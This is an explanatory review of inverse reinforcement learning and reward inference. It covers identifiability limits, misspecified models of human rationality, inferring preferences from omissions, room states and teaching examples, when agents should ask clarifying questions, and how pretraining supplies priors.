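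Work from 2025 and 2026 describes these limits in more detail but doesn't remove them. For the maximum-entropy model, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a known policy. The states can be assigned any values, and exactly one reward function fits each assignment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data doesn't help, and adds that if the reward depends only on the state, behaviour can determine it up to a constant only if the transitions meet a certain condition. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also vary in situations that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero.

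Researchers who need a single reward have to add an assumption to choose it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation, a convention that picks one reward from the set. Economists often set the reward of one reference action in each state to zero. With the bus and the walk home as reference actions, the commuter's rewards become −0.95 for walking to the station and 5.5 for the train. These rewards predict her behaviour perfectly, but the minus sign comes from the convention and isn't evidence that she dislikes walking to the station.

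*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* instead uses priors over rewards that can vary over time. One prior favours rewards that change only occasionally, and the other favours rewards that combine a small number of features. The first prior would not help to choose among the columns of the commuter's table, since none of those rewards changes over time.

### When the ambiguity does harm

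A learner rarely needs the exact reward. Skalse and Abate proved that any reward fitting a noisily rational demonstrator ranks all policies correctly, provided the learner will plan in the same environment with the same discount factor. Under those conditions, the reward in the middle column of the table would work as well as the original.

Under the optimal model, the learner still gets the best policy right, but its ranking of the other policies can be badly wrong. If a bus ride is worth −1,000, walking back and forth forever has a total reward of 0 and ranks above taking the bus to work. An agent that found the best plan would never act on this mistake, but practical planning methods often fail to find the best plan, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent.

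The two rewards predict different choices once half the trains run late. If the commuter gets 12 for arriving on time and −8 for arriving late, the train's average reward falls to 2, and the commuter should switch to the bus. If the rewards are 9 and 19 instead, the average rises to 14, and the train becomes more attractive than before. A learner that had watched the commuter for years at 10% delays would have no grounds for choosing between these predictions.

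A tiny change in how often trains are late can alter which journey a reward recommends. A reward of 60 for arriving on time and −440 for arriving late also averages 10 when 10% of trains are late. At 11% it averages 5, and the train journey is then worth 4.5, less than the bus. Skalse and Abate proved that the problem is general if the learner's model leaves S′-redistribution hidden, as all three standard models do. For any change in the transitions, however slight, some reward that perfectly fits the old behaviour then recommends the wrong policy in the new environment.

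Rewards that differ only by potential shaping still have the same optimal policies after the transitions change, because the potentials cancel along paths whatever the transitions are. But this cancellation requires the agent to plan with the same γ used in the shaping. At γ = 0.9, shaping the commuter's original reward with a potential of −400 at the station and 0 at home gives a reward of −360 for walking to the station and 410 for the train ride. The journey by train is still worth 9. An agent that planned with this shaped reward at γ = 0.89 would value the journey at 4.9 and take the bus, which is worth 5. Under the original reward, it would still take the train, which would be worth 8.9.

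These are worst cases. The theorems establish that some reward that fits the demonstrations is misleading, but a learner whose prior favoured moderate numbers would give a low probability to a reward of −440 for a late train. The theorems also rely on letting the reward depend on where an action leads. A designer can remove S′-redistribution by forbidding this, but then the learner cannot represent wanting to be on time separately from liking trains.

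Demonstrations from several environments can shrink the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave a learner full knowledge of one policy and of the transitions. It found a reward that closely reproduced the policy but didn't match the true one. Their remedy is to observe behaviour for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. Watching the commuter during a month of frequent delays, for example, would reveal whether she wants to be punctual.

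Demonstrations don't always have to determine the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that the inferred reward will carry over to new environments if the transition matrices of the observed ones are linearly independent. Roughly, this means no observed environment is a weighted mixture of the others.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers settings in which one player responds to another. Recovering the exact reward from one fixed pair of policies can be impossible in these settings, so the paper instead looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one.

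### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

So far we have assumed that the learner has the right model of how the person chooses. Real people follow none of the three models exactly, so any learner that uses one has a *misspecified* model. Skalse and Abate asked how wrong each model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

The optimal model works only if it describes the person's behavior exactly. With the noisily rational model, a learner can still find the best policy when the model is inexact, provided that in every state the real person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about λ, because an error in λ just rescales the reward. With the maximum-entropy model, the learner can likewise be wrong only about the weight on the randomness bonus.

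The condition that the best action is the most frequent one allows for random slips but not for systematic mistakes. If someone makes the same mistake every day, a learner that assumes mistakes are random will infer that she wants the result. Impatience can have a similar effect. A commuter with γ = 0.4 would value the journey by train at 4 and take the bus, even though the train ride itself is worth 10 to her. A learner that assumed γ = 0.9 would infer from this choice that the train ride was worth less than 5.6. If the station moved next door, so that she could board at once, the learner might still send her by bus.

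A very small error about γ or the transitions can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the gap between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies the same way. Under any model that leaves shaping hidden, an arbitrarily small error about γ can produce a gap of about 0.5 or more. The same is true of an arbitrarily small error about the transitions when S′-redistribution is hidden.

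A further theorem covers learners that get the person's policy slightly wrong, as any learner with limited data will. Under the two noisy models, a small error in the policy can again produce a large error in the reward. This result is less worrying because its proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes. Skalse and Abate consider such people unlikely and suggest excluding them by assumption.

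Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that using the wrong one can produce large errors, which shrink as the model improves. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied learners that are wrong about which options a person had, and found that this mistake was catastrophic in some cases. For example, if a commuter takes the bus during a rail strike that the learner doesn't know about, the learner will conclude that she prefers buses.

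One response is to build known biases into the model. Evans and colleagues, for example, did this for people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. But for every such model, someone must decide beforehand which departures from rationality to expect.

### Planners and rewards

A more ambitious approach is to infer the biases and the reward together from the same behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that this fails without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

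Three different commuters could take the same train every morning. One likes the train and chooses well. Another has exactly the opposite values and always picks the option she values least. A third has no preferences and follows a fixed routine. A learner that maximised the first commuter's reward would help the first commuter but bring about what the second least wanted.

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. Mindermann and Armstrong combined this with an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, under some reward function, any given policy falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

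The result also exposes an assumption in the Bayesian rule at the centre of this subject. The likelihood of someone's behaviour, given what they want, is

P(behaviour | reward) = Σ P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(planner),

where the sum runs over all planners. A learner can't calculate it without a prior over the ways people turn wishes into actions. The three standard models each supply one, by giving all the probability to a single planner.

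Observing the commuter in more environments can't show whether she is rational or anti-rational. If the train line closes, a rational commuter takes the bus because it is now her best option, and an anti-rational one takes it because, by her reversed values, it is the worst. The reversal in her values and the reversal in how she chooses cancel out in every environment.

### Why simplicity does not help

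A preference for simple rules lets a learner escape the no-free-lunch theorem for prediction. Mindermann and Armstrong tried the same preference for inferring rewards from demonstrations, using Kolmogorov complexity to measure the simplicity of the planner and reward together.

Applying the planner to the reward generates the behaviour, so a pair that explains the behaviour can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Two empty explanations come close to this limit. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. The other gives a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Given a description of the behaviour, a few lines of code produce either pair. Reversing the signs in both planner and reward also takes very little code, so an explanation in which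 the person is anti-rational and has the opposite values is about as simple as the rational one.

The intended explanation has to include much more, because it separates what the person wants from the mistakes they make. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, people's offers for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that no short procedure could extract such details from behaviour. What people count as a mistake varies between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. If they are right, a learner that prefers simple explanations will favour an empty one over the intended one.

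They label this last step a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest code. They exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

The phrase "about as simple" is also imprecise. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit in an explanation's description halves the learner's initial belief in it. If reversing both signs took ten extra bits, the prior would favour the rational commuter over her anti-rational double by about 1,000 to 1. That might be enough to dismiss the double, though which of the two is shorter may depend on the description language. The prior would not count against the empty explanations, which the conjecture takes to be shorter than the intended one.

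### What could separate wishes from mistakes

Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The premises needed here, which they call *normative assumptions*, are beliefs about which rewards are likely or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

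The agreement is in some tension with the variation in human judgement that supports the conjecture. But the assumptions may not need to settle every detail. Almost everyone would reject the idea that the commuter systematically works against herself, even if they disagreed about whether her daily coffee is a weakness. An assumption that broad would rule out the most dangerous explanations and leave the finer ones open.

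A learner could instead ask her what she wants, but it could use her answer only if it assumed that people usually tell the truth about their wishes. Her answer is another action, and an anti-rational person who wanted the opposite would give the same answer.

Mindermann and Armstrong consider simplicity too weak an assumption and noisy rationality too strong, because noisy rationality leaves out systematic biases. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested assumptions between the two in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to model how simulated demonstrators with various biases plan, then used it to infer what those demonstrators wanted. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks whose rewards were known. In the other, they started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the demonstrators'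 behaviour.

Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost more accuracy than learning gained. Skalse and Abate cite the work as evidence that the approach faces significant practical challenges. Both versions also relied on information that the demonstrations didn't contain, either the true rewards for some tasks or the assumption that people are close to rational.

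## What omissions and the choice of examples reveal

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem allows for a learner that makes its own assumption about how people act. In Bayes' rule, that assumption is part of the likelihood, the probability that a person with a given task in mind would have produced these examples. The assumption lets the learner infer things from what the person left out as well as from what they did. If no pilot takes a shortcut, there may be a penalty for taking it, and if a teacher could have given an example but didn't, that may be evidence against a task.

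### Shortcuts the pilots never took

Armstrong's rocket is simple enough to work this out exactly. Suppose the station is three squares away. The table compares the pilots' trip with three others: the fastest that uses acceleration 2, the fastest of all, and the fastest that loses the dice while using only accelerations of 1.

| Accelerations, turn by turn | Position after each turn | Turns | Cost besides time |
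|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | none |
| +1, +1, −2 | 0, 1, 3 | 3 | one use of acceleration 2 |
| +3, −3 | 0, 3 | 2 | the passenger's life |
| +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 6 | the dice |

Each turn scores −1 under the stated reward, so the pilots' trip totals −4. They could have scored −2 if nothing else mattered. Let d be the penalty for one use of acceleration 2, and D the penalty for a death. For a perfect pilot to prefer four turns, −4 must be at least −3 − d and at least −2 − D. So d is at least 1 and D is at least 2. The true values are 10 and 1,000.

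Losing the dice never saves time, because the rocket has to fly past the station and come back. So the pilots would keep the dice whether the penalty for losing them was zero or a million. Their trip rules out only a bonus of more than 2 for losing the dice, because they would have taken two extra turns to collect one that large.

A commenter on the first *Goal completion* post connected such limits to *shadow prices*, an idea from mathematical optimisation. A constraint's shadow price is how much the best possible result would improve if the constraint were relaxed by one unit. The standard example is the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional minimums. The shadow price of protein is what the shopper would save if the diet needed one gram less. If the cheapest diet already contains more vitamin C than required, lowering that minimum saves nothing, so its shadow price is zero. In the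 rocket example, permission to use acceleration 2 once would save one turn, permission to kill the passenger would save two, and permission to lose the dice would save none.

This partially answers Armstrong's question about the passenger and the dice. Both stayed the same in every demonstration, but the pilots gave up two turns to keep the passenger alive and nothing to keep the dice. The comparison depends on the stated reward. If the learner didn't know that each turn reduces the reward by 1, a reward of zero everywhere would explain the trip equally well.

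Armstrong expected an AI to reason one step further. Acceleration 3 leads to a state in which the passenger is dead, so there is probably a penalty for reaching that state. Acceleration 2 leads to no new state, so any penalty must be for the action itself. The first inference is uncertain because a penalty of 1 for each use of acceleration 3, with no term for the passenger, would explain the pilots' trip just as well.

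Longer trips raise the minimum penalty for a death. For a station 249,999 squares away, the farthest in Armstrong's model, the pilots need 1,000 turns, and a rocket that ignored the passenger would need 578, so the penalty for a death must be at least 422. But the minimum penalty for acceleration 2 never rises above 1. Armstrong's proof shows that replacing one acceleration of 2 with two accelerations of 1 adds a single turn and takes the rocket farther, so each use of acceleration 2 saves at most one turn. A learner therefore can't tell from these trips, however many it watches, whether acceleration 2 causes the passenger mild discomfort or agony.

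In his follow-up *Goal completion* post on algorithms, Armstrong noted that the learner also can't compare accelerations of 2 and 3, because the pilots use neither. He suggested adding figures from actuaries, or extreme examples, such as a rocket rushing to deliver medical supplies. Suppose the urgency raises the penalty for each turn to 20. The three-turn trip then totals −70 and the gentle one −80, so the pilot accepts the discomfort but still keeps the passenger alive. From this, the learner can conclude that the penalty for one use of acceleration 2 is at most 20, and that the penalty for a death is at least 20 more than the penalty for one use of acceleration 2.

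All these bounds assume that the pilots would have taken a faster trip unless something about it was bad. One commenter objected by imagining pilots who spend ten turns on a paper checklist before they start. A learner that assumed the pilots were perfect would infer a penalty for leaving early, and would also sit still for ten turns. Armstrong replied that separating such noise from performance was the next step. The commenter who brought up shadow prices suggested that the AI report the apparent penalty and ask whether it was real or "just a lack of creativity on the part of the experts".

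### Indifference and inattention

Unlike the pilots, people who teach robots often don't attend to everything that matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop. According to the paper, current methods treat this inconsistency as a sign that the laptop matters little.

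Merker and colleagues write the probability of a demonstrated path as

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …).

Each φ measures one feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. The matching θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how much attention they gave it. θ and β are multiplied, so the demonstrations can reveal only their product. A person who cares a lot about a feature (θ = 5) but gives it no attention (β = 0) behaves exactly like an attentive person who doesn't care about it.

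The method separates indifference from inattention by asking for more demonstrations. It first compares how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations with how much it varies among simulated demonstrators, some of whom cared about the feature and some of whom ignored it. If the distance to the laptop varies as much as it does among those who ignored it, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain about the laptop and requests new demonstrations with the laptop in mind. It then assumes that the person attended to the laptop in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the old ones. If the distance still varies a lot in the new demonstrations, indifference becomes the better explanation.

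Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five new demonstrations. With one neglected feature, the method recovered better rewards than asking about randomly chosen features did. There was little room for improvement when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to stay low anyway.

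Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before they gave new demonstrations, they either received no guidance, watched the robot carry out its current plan, or read a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the quality of the paths it selected, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test paths. The score rose by 0.021 on average when people read the name of the feature. It fell by 0.016 when they watched the robot and by 0.018 when they received no guidance.

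These differences are small and came mostly from how the learner used the new demonstrations. It gave the named feature extra weight, on the assumption that people had just attended to it. Without that weighting, naming the feature lowered the score by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. People given the sentence still reported concentrating on the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features, whereas people who had watched the robot often misidentified its problem. The sentence didn't measurably reduce workload, and only five of the twelve people preferred it.

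The study leaves the original question about the laptop mostly open. The participants knew from the start that all four features mattered, and the sentence always named the right feature. So the study did not test whether the robot can recognise a person who really doesn't care, or whether it can find the neglected feature in human demonstrations. As a simpler first step, the paper suggests that future versions of the robot ask whether the feature matters before requesting more demonstrations.

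Variation also can't help with features that never vary, such as the passenger and the dice. On trips to the station three squares away, a perfect pilot who ignored the passenger would kill them every time, so the passenger's fate would be constant whether or not the pilot cared about it. To tell the passenger from the dice, a learner has to consider what the pilots could have gained by behaving differently.

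### A forgotten hazard and an unbroken vase

People also leave things out when they write a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight through it.

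The paper's remedy is to treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about the one she meant. It assumes that she was likely to write a reward function to the extent that it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour).

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and the behaviour is what the robot would do in the training environment. That environment contains no lava, so her written reward is equally likely whether the true reward heavily penalises lava or ignores it. The robot therefore keeps its prior about lava, whatever number her written reward assigns to lava.

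This uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour only if it plans cautiously. Suppose lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 per square with equal probability, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves four steps worth −1 each. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot judge each path by the worst reward it considered possible. In the worst case the shortcut is 6 points worse than the detour, so this robot would take the detour.

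They tested this on small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. When the robot had a separate signal for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. When the terrain appeared only as 50 numbers per square, with no signal for lava, it did better than a robot that took the reward literally. The task was much harder when Alice based her reward on a classifier that could label only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could misclassify a lava square as a target.

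A cautious robot misses opportunities because it avoids anything Alice didn't consider, including a giant pot of gold. From the likelihood, the robot can infer only that her reward function is uninformative about new things, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots would need to ask follow-up questions.

In their Robohub article, Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov infer people's preferences from the state of the room where a robot starts work, since people have usually lived there and arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase stands in the middle of Alice's usual route and is still intact, she has probably been walking around it. A basket full of apples beside a tree suggests that she wants apples, because someone had to put them there. Dust on the vase is little evidence of what she wants, since it settles without any effort from her.

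For each candidate reward, the method works out what Alice would have done in the past if she had it, and then calculates how likely the room would be to end up as the robot finds it. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it each day. The vase would then have about a 4% chance of surviving 30 days. If a careful person never breaks it, the intact vase favours "Alice cares" by about 24 to 1. For a vase in a far corner, where the daily chance is 0.1%, the same 30 days favour "Alice cares" by only 1.03 to 1. In one of the paper's test rooms, the vase is far from anywhere Alice would go, so its survival is almost no evidence about her wishes. The dice in the rocket are like that vase, because even a pilot who didn't care about them would have kept them.

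Shah and Krasheninnikov tested the method on small grids whose workings the robot knew completely. The method needs that knowledge to simulate the past, along with an assumption about how long Alice has been acting. The reward inferred from the room can also conflict with her instructions. If the room is messy, the method finds no evidence that she values tidiness, even when she has just asked the robot to clean. The researchers added the inferred reward to the stated one with an adjustable weight, though they would rather have the robot ask her about such conflicts.

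### Examples chosen to teach

A teacher chooses examples to inform a learner, whereas Alice didn't arrange her room to inform a robot. A learner that knows the examples were chosen for this purpose can learn far more from them than one that doesn't.

Suppose a teacher has a rule about whole numbers up to 100 in mind and gives 16, 8 and 2 as examples. Two rules that fit are "powers of two from 2 to 64", which covers six numbers, and "even numbers", which covers 50. If the teacher draws each example at random from the numbers that follow the rule, the three examples have a probability of (1/6)³ under the first rule and (1/50)³ under the second. They are therefore (50/6)³, or about 579, times as likely under the first rule. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called the resulting preference for the narrower rule the *size principle*. The preference grows with every example, because someone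 drawing from all the even numbers would be less and less likely to have picked only powers of two.

Now suppose someone picks three numbers at random, without regard to the rule, and the teacher only says whether each one follows it. The numbers are 16, 8 and 2, and the teacher says yes each time. The teacher would have to say yes to all three under either rule, so the ratio is 1. The numbers and labels are the same in both cases, and only the learner's assumption about how the numbers were chosen differs.

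The email program from earlier had labels for whatever messages arrived, so the labels were equally likely under the candidate rules. Suppose the person had instead drawn three examples from the messages to show immediately, and all three were urgent messages from colleagues. The rule "colleagues' urgent messages only" covers two kinds of message, and "urgent messages" covers four. If the kinds are equally common, each example is twice as likely under the narrower rule, so the three together favour it by 2³, or 8 to 1.

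A good teacher does better than drawing examples at random. Suppose a red and a green block are side by side, with a blue one some distance away, and the teacher wants either the red block next to the blue one or all three together. Carrying the blue block to the other two achieves both goals, while carrying the red block to the blue one achieves only the first. A teacher who only wants the red block next to the blue one might make each move half the time. If both goals were initially equally plausible, a learner who sees the blue block move would then give "all three together" a probability of 67%.

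But a teacher who cares about being understood would notice that moving the blue block leaves this learner only 33% sure of the simpler goal, while moving the red one makes the learner certain of it. If the teacher chooses in proportion to these figures, they move the red block three times out of four. A learner who expects this and sees the blue block move can raise the probability of "all three together" to 80%, because a teacher with the simpler goal would probably have moved the red block. People make the same kind of inference from language. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, "some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so.

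Experiments with people and artificial agents support the idea that teaching changes demonstrations. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues found that people act differently when they show a task than when they simply do it, and that even ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works better on demonstrations meant to teach. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) studied two simulated robots, a teacher and a learner, that could arrange three blocks in 35 ways. Some teachers got an extra reward in training whenever their own policy could correctly identify the goal behind their movements. When one demonstration could serve two goals, these teachers gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary teachers.

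Some of the learners got the same kind of extra reward. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the results were as follows.

| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred correctly | Goals reached | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 |
| With extra reward | Ordinary | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary | With extra reward | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 |
| With extra reward | With extra reward | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

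With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the combined score (the product of the two percentages) rose only from 0.70 to 0.82, so careful teaching helps most when examples are scarce. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the improved learners pragmatic, but they had no model of the teacher. They had only learned to make their own actions reveal their goals, and they used their own policies to interpret the demonstrations. The teacher also told them whether each guess was right. The experiment is good evidence that clear demonstrations help, but weaker evidence that learners should assume a demonstrator is trying to be clear.

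That assumption can mislead the learner. Someone thinking of the even numbers might say "2, 4, 8" because those come to mind first. A learner that assumed the numbers were drawn at random from those that fit the rule would then favour the powers of two over the even numbers by 579 to 1. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2020), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved that taking the person literally is the more robust choice when person and learner want the same outcome.

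Milli and Dragan's result follows from comparing pairings of person and learner. When the person isn't teaching, a learner that takes them literally is by definition the best match, so a learner that expects teaching can only do as well or worse. The literal learner does at least as well if the person starts teaching it, because a teacher changes their behaviour only in ways that help. The learner that expects teaching gets the best result of all with a real teacher and the worst with someone who was just doing the task. Their experiments with human data supported the theorem and also showed that the assumption of teaching was fragile.

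The assumption seems safer for warnings, because nobody gives one by accident. In his post on algorithms, Armstrong pointed out that every good demonstration already implies countless negative ones, namely all the actions the person could have taken and didn't, so a deliberate "don't do this" must add something. People don't usually warn a driver against doing 79.99 km/h instead of 80, or against crashing into the White House and starting a nuclear war. He concluded that a warning marks an action that people think someone might well choose, and that is unusually harmful among such actions. The learner therefore finds out what people expect it to get wrong, but not how harmful the action is.

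### What the examples point to

A learner that models the source of its examples closely enough may learn about the source instead of the concept the examples were meant to show. Steiner raised this problem for a system that must infer which concept people mean from the objects they point to. The explanation that best predicts the examples is "the things the humans would give as examples". Because people make mistakes, those things can differ from the concept they intended. He expected the difference to show only once the AI was very capable and working outside its training conditions.

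His example was strawberries and realistic plastic ones. Suppose people label 1,000 photographs and mistake one plastic strawberry for a real one. If the labels mark whatever people would call a strawberry, all 1,000 are as predicted. If they mark real strawberries, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random slip on each photograph, the probability of 999 correct labels and this one mistake is 0.999⁹⁹⁹ × 0.001, or about 1 in 2,700. The labels favour the first, unintended explanation by 2,700 to 1. Another thousand photographs with one such mistake would multiply the odds by 2,700 again, so enough photographs would outweigh a prior that favours the intended concept.

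Steiner considered a reply based on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. It treats learning as a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. In Steiner's account, an ordinary learner tries to copy whatever generated its data, while a learner in the cooperative game tries to infer the true reward by treating the data as moves by someone who knows it. He compared this to looking at the moon instead of the finger pointing to it. If the person keeps pointing to real strawberries and never to plastic ones, that choice suggests that plastic ones are wrong, even if a good one could fool the person.

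In the calculation above, the intended concept lost because the learner treated the mistake as a random slip. A learner that understood the limits of human eyesight would expect someone who wanted real strawberries to mislabel a convincing plastic one. "Real strawberries" would then predict the 1,000 labels as well as its rival, and the prior could decide between them. So the reply works only if the learner has a good model of human error, and Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone can't provide one.

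Steiner also found a deeper difficulty, which is that someone has to tell the AI which part of the world is the game's second player. It could be the person, or the whole process that produces the labels, including the person's eyes and mistakes. If the AI settles on the process, it may be back to learning what people think is a strawberry. But to pick out the person, the AI has to understand what "the person" refers to, which is the same kind of problem the game was meant to solve. Steiner had hoped that designers could add reference to a learner as a separate skill, but he gave that up and decided that the AI would have to start by modelling people.

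The objection is less pressing for today's robots, because a designer can limit the candidate explanations to rewards for things like carrying cups or avoiding lava, and leave out "whatever the person would demonstrate". The problem returns for a learner that forms its own explanations from a detailed model of the world, because no designer has limited which explanations it can consider.

### Asking the person

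When the examples don't settle a question, the learner can ask people. Armstrong proposed that an agent could show people each feature it was thinking of adding to the reward, which might also alert them to issues they hadn't considered. The learner still has to assume that the answers are honest, but it can ask about exactly the cases in which the candidate tasks differ.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

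(expected result of acting well after the answer) − (expected result of acting well now).

When the rocket is three squares short of the station at velocity 3, the AI must either kill the passenger or lose the dice. If it thinks a penalty of 1,000 is equally likely to be for killing the passenger or for losing the dice, either choice has an expected penalty of 500, ignoring a few turns of delay. A reliable answer about which one matters would remove that expected penalty, so asking is worth about 500. If the AI is already 99% sure that the passenger matters, asking is worth about 10. On an ordinary trip, asking is worth nothing, because the AI would fly the same way whatever the answer.

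This value has to justify the time the person spends answering, and sometimes there is an easier way to find out. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking with simply acting and letting the user correct the result. If a mistake is easy to spot and undo, acting first may be better, but a system that deletes files or brakes a rocket can't rely on corrections. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that one person may be supervising several tasks, so each question leaves less attention for the others. An agent that searches for the missing information itself uses only its own time, but each failed search makes the next one less promising.

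The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an agent that takes 30 actions to build the wrong table for a quarterly report before it realises the user meant fiscal quarters. A question at the second step would have prevented this. But an agent that asks too soon may ask about something it would have found out anyway. To measure the effect of timing, the paper supplied the missing information at different points in 84 incomplete tasks. None of the four frontier models it tested naturally asked at the best time. One strategy was to ask too much, in 52% of sessions, and another was never to ask.

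An agent that questions every instruction would catch all the vague ones, so frequent asking can hide poor judgement about when a question is needed. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how accurately they judged this.

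Training can also improve the questions a model asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model that matched GPT-5's performance on software tasks with a simulated user, with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. The training made the model more likely to ask questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model to ask about pictures. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user and earned a reward for each missing detail it recovered. When it could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 78.2%, compared with 27.7% before training. Without questions, it recovered 13.6%, slightly less than the untrained model's 14.8%, so its gains came from asking better questions rather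 than better guessing. When it could choose when to stop, it stopped too early and missed more details.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people each tried to recreate six pictures. They wrote a request, answered as many questions as they liked, and then received a generated image. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, and the images were closer to the originals. A round took about 440 seconds instead of 534. But the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. The study didn't measure how tiring people found the task.

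The participants could look at the target picture whenever they answered, but people who ask for a picture usually have only a rough idea of it and may want the assistant to decide some details. If the assistant asks about the wood of a table they hadn't pictured, they may have no preference, or may form one only because they were asked.

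## Prior knowledge carried over from earlier training

An assistant that draws a table for someone may have to ask about the wood, but it has already learned what a table is from other data. In Bayes' rule, such knowledge belongs to the prior. The main form of transfer learning today is *pretraining* followed by *fine-tuning*, in which a model learns first from a very large general dataset and then from a much smaller set of examples of the task.

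### Why a few examples can be enough

Steiner explained the mechanism by imagining someone with broken Latin talking to an ancient Roman. The speaker could get the Roman to pick out horses with a few gestures, even though a program that recognises horses might have to be very large, because the Roman already has a concept of horses. Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, is physically much simpler than a horse but would be harder to convey. The speaker could explain it in words only by teaching the Roman a lot about the world, so the explanation would be many times longer than the word "equus".

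Steiner treated the word "equus" as a label in a code and estimated its length at about 12 bits. Under the usual simplicity prior, a concept with a 12-bit label starts with a probability of about 2⁻¹², or 1 in 4,096. Suppose each example fits the intended concept and cuts the weight on its rivals to a sixteenth of what it was. Since 16³ = 4,096, three examples bring the concept to even odds against all its rivals combined, and a fourth makes the odds 16 to 1. A concept with a 1,000-bit label would need 250 examples to reach even odds.

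Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, and earlier training in effect determines that language. Steiner wanted a learner with short codes for concepts that people find obvious and long codes for concepts they would find alien.

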